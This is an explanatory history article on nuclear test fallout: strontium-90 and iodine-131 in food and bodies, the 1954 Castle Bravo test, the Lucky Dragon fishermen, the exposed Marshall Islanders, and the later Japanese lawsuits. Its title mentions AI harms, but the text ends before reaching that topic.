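# Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban: the Lucky Dragon, strontium-90 in children's teeth, and whether AI harms could have a similar effect

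## How nuclear tests spread radioactivity, and what it does to the body

Radioactive fallout is material from a nuclear explosion that falls back to the ground, either near the site within hours or around the world over months and years. Between 1945 and 1980, five countries set off 504 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, counting the two bombs dropped on Japan. Their combined energy equaled 440 million tons of TNT, or roughly 29,000 Hiroshima bombs. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) ranks atmospheric tests as the main source of the world population's exposure to man-made radioactivity in the environment. Evidence of harm from fallout strengthened a public campaign against testing in the 1950s, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited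 Test Ban Treaty, which allowed them to test only underground.

### From the fireball to the ground

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In fission, a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits into two smaller ones, one lighter than the other. Most of these fragments are radioactive, meaning they are unstable and eventually change into something else, giving off radiation. Nuclei split in different ways, so one explosion produces many kinds of fragment. By UNSCEAR's figures, about 35 of every 1,000 fissions yield an atom of strontium-90 and about 29 yield one of iodine-131. These two caused most of the public worry about fallout because the body collects both.

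Iodine-131 and strontium-90 differ greatly in half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so only about a thousandth is left after 80 days. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, and more than a fifth of what fell in 1963 is still around in 2026. Fast decay also means intense radiation while it lasts. Just after an explosion, the iodine-131 produces about a thousand times as many decays per second as the strontium-90, even though it has fewer atoms.

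In thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, a fission explosion forces heavy forms of hydrogen to fuse. Fusion releases far more energy but makes no strontium-90 or iodine-131, so a bomb's total yield is a poor guide to its fallout. The largest test ever, a Soviet explosion of 50 megatons (million tons of TNT) in 1961, got only 3% of its energy from fission, or 1.5 megatons. Castle Bravo, the American test of 1954 that contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and several inhabited atolls, had less than a third of that total yield but an estimated 9 megatons of fission. UNSCEAR's figures imply that all the atmospheric tests together spread only about 120 kilograms of strontium-90 around the globe.

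The amount of debris that falls nearby depends mainly on the height of the explosion. The fireball vaporises everything inside it. If it touches the surface, it also draws up soil, coral or water, and the radioactive vapour condenses onto this heavier matter as the cloud cools. The larger grains fall within hours, in a long plume downwind. For a burst at ground level, UNSCEAR assumes that half of the strontium-90 and iodine-131 falls within a few thousand kilometres, as do three quarters of the elements that condense at higher temperatures, such as zirconium.

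If a fireball doesn't touch the ground, it picks up no soil to carry its debris down. The debris particles are very fine, and nearly all of them drift away and spread thinly over a much larger area. UNSCEAR counts an explosion as an airburst if its height in metres is at least 55 × Y^0.4, where Y is the yield in thousands of tons of TNT. The threshold is about 160 metres for a bomb of Hiroshima's size and about 2.6 kilometres for one of 15 megatons. Simon, Bouville and Land of the US National Cancer Institute explain in *American Scientist* (2006) that the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs left little fallout because they exploded well above the ground. Both were well over their thresholds, and the radiation that injured people there came almost entirely from the explosions themselves.

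Large explosions also push debris into the stratosphere, ten kilometres up or more, where there is no rain to wash it out. UNSCEAR estimates that strontium-90 stayed in the atmosphere for a little over a year on average. Iodine-131 decays much faster, so less than 5% of the iodine-131 that reached the ground came through the stratosphere, compared with about 90% of the strontium-90. Iodine was therefore dangerous mostly in the days and weeks after a test, especially downwind, while strontium fell around the world for years. From 1953 to 1965 the northern hemisphere generally received about five times as much strontium as the southern, and fallout was heaviest between 40 and 50 degrees north, the latitudes of New York, Chicago and Paris.

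### From grass to bone

Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, and living things handle the two in much the same way. Rain carries strontium-90 onto pasture, where some of it sticks to the leaves and the rest enters the soil, from which roots keep absorbing it long afterwards. Cows eat the grass, some of the strontium passes into their milk, and people drink it. UNSCEAR predicts how much ends up in food by adding the contributions from the current year's fallout, most of which lands directly on plants; the previous year's fallout, which arrives partly through stored food; and what remains in the soil from all earlier years. Diets therefore stay contaminated after the tests stop.

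Animals absorb calcium more readily than strontium. Mammals absorb only 20 to 30% of the strontium they swallow, according to *Stable Isotope and Trace Element Studies on Gladiators and Contemporary Romans*, which uses the strontium in ancient bones to reconstruct diets. But nearly all the strontium that the body keeps goes into bones and teeth, where it takes calcium's place in the mineral. Because cows also absorb calcium more readily, they filter out some of the strontium before it reaches their milk. Rosenthal reports in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that the American adult diet as a whole contained 1.2 to 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did. Milk became the food people monitored most closely because it supplied most of the calcium in American and European diets. In countries where people got their calcium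 from grain, milk was a poor guide to how much strontium-90 they were taking in.

Because strontium travels with calcium, scientists measured strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium, also called strontium units. One picocurie is about two atoms decaying each minute. In St. Louis, where Rosenthal worked, the monthly average in milk peaked in June 1963 at 38 picocuries per gram of calcium. A litre of milk has a little over a gram of calcium, so about a hundred strontium-90 atoms were decaying every minute in each litre.

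Growing children took up the most strontium-90. Adults who lived through the testing years had formed most of their bone before there was any strontium-90 to absorb, and even in the vertebrae, less than 8% of an adult's strontium is replaced each year. Children constantly add new bone, made from what they are currently eating. Adults' bodies take up calcium more readily than strontium, but Rosenthal cites evidence that infants do not discriminate between the two in their first 60 days. He calculates that, per gram of calcium, the new teeth of bottle-fed infants contain about 80% as much strontium-90 as their food, compared with 35% for older children. For a fetus, he puts the figure at 18% of the level in the mother's diet, because her body filters out some of the strontium first.

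Strontium-90 in bone gives off beta particles, fast electrons that can cross a centimetre or two of tissue. They can reach the marrow, where blood cells form, so the main dangers are bone cancer and leukaemia, as *Medical Therapy of Patients Contaminated with Radioactive Cesium or Iodine* notes.

Iodine-131 also reaches people through grass and milk, but much faster, and the thyroid gland in the neck concentrates it. The dose depended heavily on what milk a child drank. In an example from Simon and colleagues, a girl born in 1951 in St. George, Utah, downwind of the Nevada test site, would have received a thyroid dose of about 0.04 gray if she drank no milk, 0.3 gray if she drank commercial cow's milk, and 2 gray, about 50 times the dose without milk, if she drank goat's milk.

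### Measuring the dose

The gray, the unit of absorbed dose, is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. A dose of 4 gray to the whole body would warm it by only about a thousandth of a degree, but without treatment it kills almost half of the people who receive it. Radiation does this damage by knocking electrons off atoms, not by heating tissue. This can break DNA directly or create reactive chemicals that attack it. By comparison, a whole-body CT scan gives 15 to 20 milligray (thousandths of a gray), and a transatlantic flight about 0.02 milligray.

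Some kinds of radiation do more harm per joule than others, and some organs are more vulnerable. The sievert is a unit of dose that accounts for both. Fallout emits mostly beta and gamma radiation, for which one gray to the whole body counts as one sievert. A sievert is a large dose, so most figures are given in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert. The average person today receives about 3 millisieverts a year from all sources, including natural and medical ones, according to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016).

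By comparison, the worldwide dose from fallout was small. UNSCEAR estimates that it peaked in 1963 at an average of 0.11 millisieverts, less than a twentieth of what people now receive in an ordinary year. Over all the years in which the debris will irradiate people, the average dose adds up to 3.5 millisieverts, a little more than one ordinary year's worth. These averages don't reflect the much higher doses that some people received, such as the girl in Utah with the goat and especially the Marshall Islanders. Because the average dose was so small, officials could call the global risk slight without miscalculating. Their critics multiplied the same small risk by the world's population to estimate the total harm.

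### Sickness within weeks, cancer after years

Radiation harms people in two different ways. Doses of around a gray or more, received over a short time, kill cells faster than the body can replace them. Nausea and vomiting come first, often within hours. Over the following weeks, the patient's hair may fall out and their blood count drops, leaving them vulnerable to bleeding and infection. This is radiation sickness. Attribution, which means showing that a particular harm came from a particular source, is fairly easy for radiation sickness because the symptoms follow soon after a known event, get worse with the dose, and form a pattern that few other things produce.

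Radiation can also cause cancer. Leukaemia and thyroid cancer can appear within a decade of exposure, while other tumours may take far longer, and the added risk lasts for life. (In the 1950s many people feared inherited defects more than cancer, but decades of studies of exposed parents have not found them.) A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other under the microscope, so researchers can detect the effect only by comparing large groups of people and finding more cases in the group with the higher dose. Müller, in *Attributing Health Effects and Inferring Risks at Low Doses*, distinguishes health effects, which have been observed, from health risks, which are expected. Radiation sickness is a health effect in this sense, while almost everything people have said about cancer from worldwide fallout concerns health risks.

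Cancers caused by fallout are hard to detect because so many people get cancer anyway. Simon and colleagues estimate that external radiation from Nevada and global fallout might eventually cause about 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal, among Americans alive in 1952. About 60 million people in that population would get cancer regardless, so fallout raised the average person's lifetime risk from 42% to about 42.015%. Any change in how much people smoke would hide an increase that small. The effect on thyroid cancer is larger because the disease is rarer and the doses were higher. The Nevada tests would cause perhaps 49,000 extra cases, on top of some 400,000 expected without them, though the number of extra cases could be anywhere from 11,300 to 212,000. Even so, the chance that fallout caused a given patient's thyroid cancer would average only about one in nine.

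Researchers did not count these cases but estimated them from people who received larger doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by extrapolating to doses too small for any study to test. The usual method is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. Under this model, a million people who each receive one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) will suffer as many extra cancers as a thousand people who each receive one sievert. If there is a threshold somewhere above one millisievert, the million people will suffer no extra cancers from that dose.

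Much therefore depends on this assumption. The argument for it is that a single hit on DNA can be enough to start a cancer, and a smaller dose reduces the number of hits but not the damage each one does. The argument against it is that cells repair most such damage and might repair all of it when there is little. Scientists were already arguing over this in the 1950s. The debate about low doses was still going on half a century later (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

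### Who was testing, and what the treaty banned

By 1954 three countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States from 1945, the Soviet Union from 1949 and Britain from 1952. All three signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remain legal as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

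## The Lucky Dragon and the Marshall Islanders, 1954

Early on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo on an islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the first shot in a test series called Castle. The fallout burned and sickened the 23 men of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and contaminated more than 200 people on atolls to the east. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a US government history, call Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. The government had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, and it wanted to keep the word "hydrogen" out of the discussion. It could no longer control what the public learned once the boat returned to Japan two weeks later.

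### The explosion

The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Histories of the weapon usually trace the error to the two kinds of lithium in its fuel. The designers counted only on lithium-6 to turn into tritium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most readily, but lithium-7 produced tritium as well. The US government was still keeping its own account of the mistake secret in 2014, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

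American scientists also misjudged where the debris would go. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built and tested the country's nuclear weapons and also judged whether the tests were safe. It expected the cloud to be so hot and large that it would carry nearly all the radioactive material into the stratosphere, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026). There the debris would thin out and lose most of its radioactivity over weeks or months before any of it came down.

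The Bravo bomb stood on a reef at Bikini. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), the fireball vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water and left a crater a mile wide. Much of the radioactive debris therefore fell within hours, in a plume that stretched east. The Archive, relying on Kunkle and Ristvet, attributes the contamination to the explosion itself, which threw up the reef like a volcano and dropped it nearby. Officials at the time blamed a shift in the wind. Ted Taylor, a physicist who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, later said: "Obviously, we didn't know what the hell we were doing."

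### Two weeks on a contaminated boat

The Lucky Dragon was fishing about 100 miles east of Bikini. The US Navy had announced a danger area of 57,000 square miles around the test site, and the boat was 14 miles outside it. The Navy had drawn the boundary to keep foreign observers from learning about the tests, not because of fallout. Nobody had warned the crew that a test was coming, and American radar and search planes failed to spot them. Once the Americans learned what had happened, they made the danger area ten times larger.

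Matashichi Oishi, who had just turned 20, saw yellow light flood into the cabin. A rumble like an earthquake followed some minutes later. After a few hours, white flakes began to fall and continued for about two hours, thickly enough for the men to leave footprints on the deck. Some of the crew tasted the flakes and found them gritty, like sand. Oishi later wrote that the ash was neither hot nor smelly and that he felt no sense of danger (Shimotaka, 2025, *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*). The crew kept hauling in their lines until shortly before noon, then set off for Japan.

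That night Oishi was dizzy and nauseous. About a week later his hair began to fall out. The men had washed down the deck, but some of the ash remained, and they ate and slept next to it for 13 days. A few of them wrapped samples in paper and kept them as mementos.

The boat reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March with more than nine tons of tuna. Its owner saw the crew's blistered skin and sent them to hospital. On 16 March the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Tokyo newspaper, reported that 23 fishermen had encountered a nuclear test at Bikini and had radiation sickness. The AEC described the test as routine.

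Early estimates put the crew's exposure at about 70 roentgens, which would deposit a little less than 0.7 gray in the body. Merril Eisenbud, the AEC's first health and safety chief, thought the true dose might be 2, 10 or even 100 times higher, though 100 times would have killed everyone on board. Later research put it at 290 roentgens, or nearly 3 gray, more than 70 times the maximum the AEC allowed its own staff. That is fairly close to 4 gray, a dose that kills almost half of those who go untreated.

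### What was in the ash

The doctors treating the crew wanted to know which radioactive elements the men had breathed in and swallowed, because a treatment that removes strontium from the bones may do nothing for iodine in the thyroid. The Americans knew what the bomb contained but would not tell the doctors.

Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist at Osaka City Medical University, was one of the first to ask what the ash contained. Part of the catch had already reached Osaka, and the local health department called him to the fish market. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute on a radiation meter, but tuna from the Lucky Dragon gave as many as 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Nishiwaki took the night train to Yaizu and found that the fishermen themselves were radioactive. He wrote to the AEC asking for a list of the elements that might be in the ash, but received no reply.

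The United States sent experts, who complained that the Japanese let them see few of the patients and gave them only small portions of the ash. The patients kept away because, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry, they feared that American doctors would treat them as experimental material. Eisenbud's report described the "uncooperative atmosphere" in Japan but did not mention that the American specialists were withholding the composition of the fallout for security reasons.

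Japanese chemists therefore identified the radioactive substances in the fallout themselves. *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019) describes how Nobutaka Ikeda collected samples from the boat and took them to Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, where about a dozen researchers worked on them day and night with little rest. A laboratory can identify radioactive substances without help from the bomb's makers by separating the elements in a sample and timing how quickly their radiation fades. Within about a month the group had identified 27, including strontium-89, yttrium-90 and cerium-141. Ikeda recalled that they were worried about the crew, and that an error would have disgraced Japanese science. Japanese scientists could not do research on atomic energy during the American occupation, which had ended only in 1952.

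Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in the ash. This explains much of the American secrecy, because the right laboratory could work out one of the weapon's main secrets from a handful of ash. Uranium-237 hardly exists in nature, but it forms in quantity when very fast neutrons, such as those from fusion, strike ordinary uranium. Nishiwaki took the Japanese data to Europe that summer and gave them to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Rotblat had heard that hydrogen bombs were cleaner than the bombs of 1945. He concluded from the data that Bravo had worked in three stages: a fission bomb set off fusion, and neutrons from the fusion then split a shell of uranium around it. The last stage made the bomb cheap, powerful and extremely dirty.

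American officials had a real secret to protect as well as their reputations, but their silence did not protect it, because the crew had brought the ash home. Their silence also left Japanese doctors without information they needed and gave Japanese newspapers a second story, about a country that had injured the fishermen and then refused to help treat them.

### Strauss's statement of 31 March

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, gave the official version at a press conference with President Eisenhower on 31 March. He said the boat must have been well inside the danger area, and that caustic material from the vaporised coral, rather than radioactivity, had probably burned the men's skin. He said their blood counts were comparable to those of American weather station staff who were fit for duty. He denied that fish were widely contaminated, and said the only contaminated ones had been in the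 Lucky Dragon's open hold.

The boat had been outside the danger area, and the AEC's own doctors soon contradicted Strauss on the crew's health. By early May its Division of Biology and Medicine had examined blood counts and urine samples from Japan. The men had taken radioactive material into their bodies, and the white cell counts of the worst affected were so low that it was "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover." Officials drafted a statement for use if one of them died. They sent the assessment to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC and asked its members to keep it confidential.

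It is harder to say how much of this Strauss knew in March. American officials began discussing compensation on 17 March, three days after the boat docked, so they hardly thought the injuries were trivial. But Strauss also told colleagues that the Lucky Dragon might be a "Red spy outfit" and asked the CIA to investigate, so he seems to have taken the idea seriously. The US embassy in Tokyo asked the Japanese government about the crew's politics and whether they listened to communist radio stations. The Foreign Ministry found no communist connections.

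Okuaki thinks the AEC understood the danger of ocean contamination and was not hiding results. It had started measuring radioactivity in seawater and fish the year before and did not yet have enough data to say anything with confidence. It sampled a wide area where any contamination would have been very dilute, found none, and declared the sea safe to calm the public.

The press conference was a poor way to calm the public, if that was the aim. When asked what a hydrogen bomb could do, Strauss answered that one could be made large enough to destroy any city. Americans who had paid little attention to Japanese fishermen now had a threat to their own cities to think about.

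### The tuna and the voyage of the Shunkotsu Maru

Japan got much of its protein from the sea, and some of the Lucky Dragon's catch had been sold before anyone tested it for radioactivity. Health officials tracked down the rest in markets across the country and buried it. Fish prices collapsed. Fishmongers put up signs promising that they sold no radioactive tuna, and the panic deepened when a report spread that the emperor had stopped eating fish.

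The US embassy announced on 24 March that fish caught outside the immediate test area posed little or no danger. It said currents would make any radioactivity harmless within a few miles and undetectable within 500. But embassy officials and the American fishing industry had asked Japan not to export contaminated fish to the United States, and the US Food and Drug Administration had set a limit of 100 counts a minute for imported tuna. The contradiction infuriated the Japanese. At the AEC's suggestion, Japan adopted the American limit for its own market and ordered fishermen to dump any fish above it at sea.

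A limit of 100 counts was only about four times the reading of a normal fish. A tuna that exceeded it was certainly contaminated, but eating one meal of it would not necessarily have caused noticeable harm. The fear was probably much greater than the medical danger. Japan had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna by the end of June, and about a million by December. The fish were radioactive, although Eisenbud, who saw no radioactive fish during two weeks in Japan, suspected the fishermen of dumping tuna that had gone bad. In July a Food and Drug Administration official told the State Department that a cannery on the American west coast had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The department decided for the time being not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

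In May the Japanese Fisheries Agency sent 22 scientists towards Bikini on a ship called the Shunkotsu Maru to find out how far the contamination reached. It also hoped they would confirm the American assurances and bring customers back. They returned on 4 July, after 51 days at sea, with results that contradicted the assurances. Radioactive water had stayed together in the currents, above all the North Equatorial Current, instead of mixing evenly into the Pacific. At 350 miles from Bikini, a litre of seawater gave more than 7,000 counts a minute. Plankton took up the radioactive material, small fish ate the plankton, and tuna ate the small fish. The only comforting result, which the agency and the American press stressed, was that the waters south of the Marshall Islands were much cleaner.

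Hardly anyone had measured fallout moving through a marine food chain on this scale before, and the AEC had assumed that the ocean would dilute it to harmless levels. The voyage provided evidence that the problem extended beyond the Lucky Dragon. It did not establish how many people the fish would harm, which would have required estimates of small doses to millions of people. Scientists would soon disagree about such estimates in the debate over strontium-90.

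The Americans responded by pressing for looser limits, up to 500 counts a minute. At the end of December 1954 the Japanese government ended its inspections, saying the fish were not dangerous enough to need them. The market recovered quickly, but the historian Toshihiro Higuchi points out in Distillations that the contamination remained.

### The death of Aikichi Kuboyama

Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in hospital on 23 September 1954, aged 40. The *New York Times* called him the first person to die from a hydrogen bomb. Japan and the United States agreed that his liver had failed but disagreed about why.

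Japanese doctors attributed the death to radiation. American officials and doctors argued that Kuboyama had died of hepatitis, a viral infection of the liver, which he had caught from blood transfusions in hospital. This was quite possible, because nobody in 1954 could test donated blood for hepatitis viruses. The crew's later health also gives the argument some support, because their main long-term problem was liver disease, while Marshall Islanders who took in more radioactive iodine mostly had thyroid problems. If radiation alone had damaged the fishermen's livers, one might expect more liver damage among the islanders, although their external doses were lower.

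Even if hepatitis killed Kuboyama, the bomb was still partly to blame. Doctors gave the men transfusions because radiation had damaged their bone marrow and they could not make enough blood cells, which also left them less able to fight infection. On either account, Kuboyama would very probably have survived the year if the ash had not fallen on the boat. The National Security Archive says only that radiation may have made the liver disease worse.

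The US government gave the widow a cheque for a million yen, about $2,800. Negotiations over the larger claim had been going on since the spring. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida had nearly decided to ask for $4.2 million before the Foreign Ministry talked the sum down to $1 million. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the losses from Bravo and other American tests, without admitting liability, and Japan gave up any further claims.

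The Japanese government had never wanted a confrontation. On 9 April 1954, when the crew were in hospital and the fish market had collapsed, Foreign Minister Katsuo Okazaki said that Japan would not ask the Americans to stop testing, because the tests were indispensable to the security of the democratic countries. By October the government was asking the Americans to hold the tests farther away or make them smaller. Pressure for a ban came from the public, whose petition campaign soon went far beyond anything the government was prepared to say.

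### The Marshall Islanders

On Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles east of Bikini, the fallout arrived within hours. The islanders had nowhere to sail to and no idea what it was. Some fallout also reached Ailinginae, Utirik and Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen were stationed. American forces did not evacuate the people of Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the explosion, by which time a great deal of radioactive debris had fallen on them. Strauss later told the secretary of state that they had left "immediately".

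Steven Simon and colleagues estimated the islanders' doses in 2010. The table lists those doses beside earlier estimates for the fishermen. The external dose comes from radioactive material outside the body, and the thyroid dose from what people breathed in and swallowed.

| Group | People | External dose (gray) | Thyroid dose (gray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon crew | 23 | 2.9 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
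| Rongelap | 64 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Rongerik (US servicemen) | 28 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| Utirik | 157 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The fishermen received almost twice as much external radiation as the people of Rongelap, which helps to explain why they were visibly ill. But the thyroid dose on Rongelap was at least six times the fishermen's, and nearly four times that of the girl in Utah who drank goat's milk. The islanders' greatest danger was from cancers that would take years to appear. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders, far more than the 236 whom the Americans evacuated.

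The AEC knew about the islanders well before the Lucky Dragon reached port. On 12 March General Kenneth Fields, who ran its weapons programme, warned the test's commanders that his superiors would want an explanation. The public learned of the islanders only because a US marine had written home about the evacuation of badly burned islanders, and news agencies obtained the letters in mid-March. The AEC denied that anyone had been hurt while secretly setting up Project 4.1, a medical study of how people respond to heavy fallout, with the evacuees as its subjects.

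The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory, so the islanders had the right to petition the UN. On 20 April 1954 representatives of the Congress of the Marshall Islands petitioned for an end to the tests, describing land as the "very life of the people". If ending the tests was impossible, they asked for every possible precaution, instruction in how to protect themselves, and payment for what they had lost.

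The National Security Archive recounts that the AEC and the State Department drafted the reply together. They called the requests "eminently reasonable", said that the tests served general peace and security, and saw no medical grounds for expecting lasting harm to the islanders' health. The AEC made that medical judgement while also wanting to keep testing. Only two months had passed since Bravo, too soon for a thyroid tumour to develop, so the lack of symptoms was no reason to rule out later tumours.

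The petition worried American officials more than the reply suggests. India's representative at the UN, Krishna Menon, was asking whether any nuclear testing in a trust territory was legal. Mason Sears, the American representative on the UN Trusteeship Council, warned that even close allies might not support the United States after a second accident like Bravo, and he urged prompt compensation.

Compensation for the Marshall Islanders came slowly. The people of Bikini, whom the Americans had moved off their atoll in 1946 to make room for the tests, received a payment in 1956. The islanders exposed to Bravo's fallout got nothing until the mid-1960s, about ten years after Japan received its $2 million. Another 24 years passed before the United States set up a trust fund for the Marshall Islands. The people of Utirik had gone home in 1954, but Rongelap was too contaminated, and in the spring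 of 1955 officials were still discussing when its people could return.

Mina Titus was on Rongelap in March 1954, when she was six months old. At 71 she told Shimotaka about the scars on her leg, which she believes are burns from the fallout. Surgeons have removed her whole thyroid, and her father, who was also exposed, died of thyroid cancer. Nobody can prove that fallout caused any one of these illnesses. But given the doses on Rongelap and how rare thyroid cancer is, fallout is a much more likely explanation there than it would be for a patient in Chicago.

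On 1 October 2026 the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that the Marshallese were still waiting for justice, according to the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The office said the 67 American tests of 1946 to 1958 had affected the health of virtually every Marshallese family. It called for reparations, the release of classified records, and an acknowledgement from the UN body that had let the tests go on.

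### The other fishing boats

About 1,000 other Japanese boats, with perhaps 10,000 men aboard, were working in waters that the Castle tests contaminated between March and May. Naito (2023), a lawyer for some of the fishermen, gives these figures in *Special Report*. Inspectors met the boats in port and made many crews dump their catch, but the men received little or no medical follow-up.

One of these fishermen was 17 when he sailed on a small tuna boat, the Hime Maru, in July 1954. He told the courts that the crew knew nothing about the tests. They bathed in seawater and rainwater and ate plenty of the tuna they caught. When they docked in Tokyo in August, an inspector held a Geiger counter to his body and the needle swung a long way. The authorities made the crew throw away the fish, and the men earned nothing for the voyage. Doctors diagnosed him with prostate cancer when he was about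 64.

By Naito's account, men like this said little for decades because they were paid according to their catch, and talk of radiation made fish hard to sell. In 1985, some high school students in Kochi, on the island of Shikoku, were interviewing atomic bomb survivors when they met the mother of a fisherman who had been exposed to radiation at Nagasaki and again near Bikini. The students started looking for others like him. For years the government said it could not find its records, but in 2014, after pressure from a support group, it released documents on 556 boats. The documents showed some exposure on 12 of them, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's 2018 editorial *Japanese government must adopt relief measures immediately for victims of nuclear fallout*.

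Forty-five former crew members and relatives then sued the Japanese state, arguing that it had hidden the records and deprived them of the chance to seek compensation from the United States. The Kochi District Court ruled against them in July 2018. The court accepted that the fishermen had been exposed to radiation, but not that the government had deliberately concealed the exposure, according to The Japan Times (2018). It also held that the 20-year time limit for such claims had run out, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center noted. Twenty-nine plaintiffs appealed and lost again in December 2019, UPI (2019) reported.

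In its 2019 judgment, the Takamatsu High Court found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The judges agreed that in 1955 American officials had wanted a quick, cheap settlement that would keep the antinuclear movement from growing. Once Japan had taken the money, its officials had their own reasons not to want more victims in the news. But the judges noted that newspapers had reported on other contaminated boats in 1954, and that the government had sent the Shunkotsu Maru on a second survey in 1956, a year after the alleged cover-up began. They also reasoned that a government intent on secrecy could have destroyed the files. This last argument is strong against a 60-year conspiracy but much weaker against ordinary neglect, which would have left the fishermen in the same position.

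A separate dispute concerns the seamen's insurance scheme, run by the Japan Health Insurance Association, which pays for sailors' work-related illnesses. The association refused 11 claims at the end of 2017. In September 2019 it published a second assessment covering men from other boats, and a Health Ministry appeals board (2019) rejected an appeal from a deckhand with prostate cancer.

The two sides disagree about the doses. According to Naito, the insurer says that the men received less than 1 millisievert and that only doses above 100 millisieverts can count as a cause of cancer. Experts for the fishermen examined damaged chromosomes and tooth enamel and estimated more than 500 millisieverts, and blood tests from 1954 suggested over 1,000 for some men. The insurer's figure is less than a person receives in an ordinary year, while the experts' figures for some of the men would concern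 any radiation doctor. The insurer's threshold is also part of a long-running dispute over low doses, since under the linear no-threshold model any dose adds some risk. But even that model could not show that radiation caused one man's prostate cancer, a common disease in old age. The case was still before the Tokyo District Court in November 2023.

### Why the 23 fishermen became the symbol

Bravo exposed far more islanders than fishermen to dangerous doses of radiation. The islanders also had less medical help and waited longer for compensation, yet most people who have heard of the test know it through the Lucky Dragon.

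The most important reason is probably that the boat left American control. On the islands, the government that had run the test also administered the territory, examined the patients and decided what to announce, so it could deny for weeks that anyone had been hurt. The Lucky Dragon brought sick men, radioactive fish and fallout to Japan, which had competing newspapers and a parliamentary opposition. Reporters there covered the men's condition every day. Ambassador John Allison complained to Washington about an unscrupulous press and scientists who talked too much, but the islanders had no such press or scientists to draw attention to their injuries.

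The scientists mattered as much as the reporters. Without Kimura's laboratory and the Shunkotsu Maru, the public would have had to rely on the AEC to say what the ash was and how far it had spread. Hamblin, in *Do we need to change how we recount the Lucky Dragon incident?*, argues that historians have concentrated too much on the crew. He and Linda Richards point out that Japanese researchers were already saying in the mid-1950s that fallout was a problem for whole oceans and later generations, and were asking what right any country had to expose others to it. These ideas influenced American scientists who later campaigned against testing. On this view, the 23 crewmen drew the public's attention to fallout, and the researchers gave people reason to think it might harm them too.

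Few people in Tokyo expected to be within 100 miles of a hydrogen bomb, but almost all of them ate fish, so food brought the danger into ordinary homes. In Higuchi's view, Bravo's main effect was to make people realise that they could be exposed to fallout through food, water and air, even far from a test.

The Japanese public reacted strongly to the story because of Hiroshima. American censors had restricted news about the effects of the atomic bombs until the occupation ended in April 1952, and many Japanese had only just learned the details. Allison reported that people were asking why they had to remain the world's only victims of nuclear weapons. If the Lucky Dragon had come home three years earlier, occupation censors might well have suppressed the story, and the laboratories would have been much less prepared.

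None of these explanations is enough by itself, because the other Japanese crews had nearly all the same advantages. They too came home to a free press, alert scientists, a public worried about its fish, and the memory of Hiroshima. Some of them made the news in 1954, and then the country forgot them for 30 years. The Takamatsu judges attributed the Lucky Dragon's fame to what the newspapers chose to cover. That is partly right, but the newspapers had an obvious reason for their choice. The Lucky Dragon's men came ashore with burned skin and falling hair two weeks after they saw the explosion, and one of them was dead by autumn. Nobody needed statistics to connect their injuries with the bomb. The connection was harder to see for the fisherman from the Hime Maru, who saw a radiation detector's needle swing at 17 and developed cancer nearly half a century later.

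## The dispute over strontium-90, 1953 to 1959

Like the fisherman from the Hime Maru, most people on earth had been exposed to fallout from nuclear tests by the mid-1950s, and no doctor could find anything wrong with them as a result. Strontium-90 from their food was collecting in their bones. Chemists learned to measure it well, and by 1957 the US government and its critics broadly agreed on how much there was, but disagreed about how many people it would kill and whether better weapons were worth those deaths.

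### Project Sunshine

The AEC first studied worldwide fallout in Project Gabriel, a secret study of how many weapons could explode in a nuclear war before their fallout endangered people far from any target. The answer depended on how much strontium-90 passes from air to soil, from soil to food and from food to bone, and the available figures were very uncertain. In the summer of 1953 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, brought in a few experts to review the problem. RAND reported that the tests had already scattered several kilograms of strontium-90 around the world, probably enough to detect in soil, food and people anywhere. The AEC could therefore measure the amounts it had been guessing, in a survey it named Project Sunshine.

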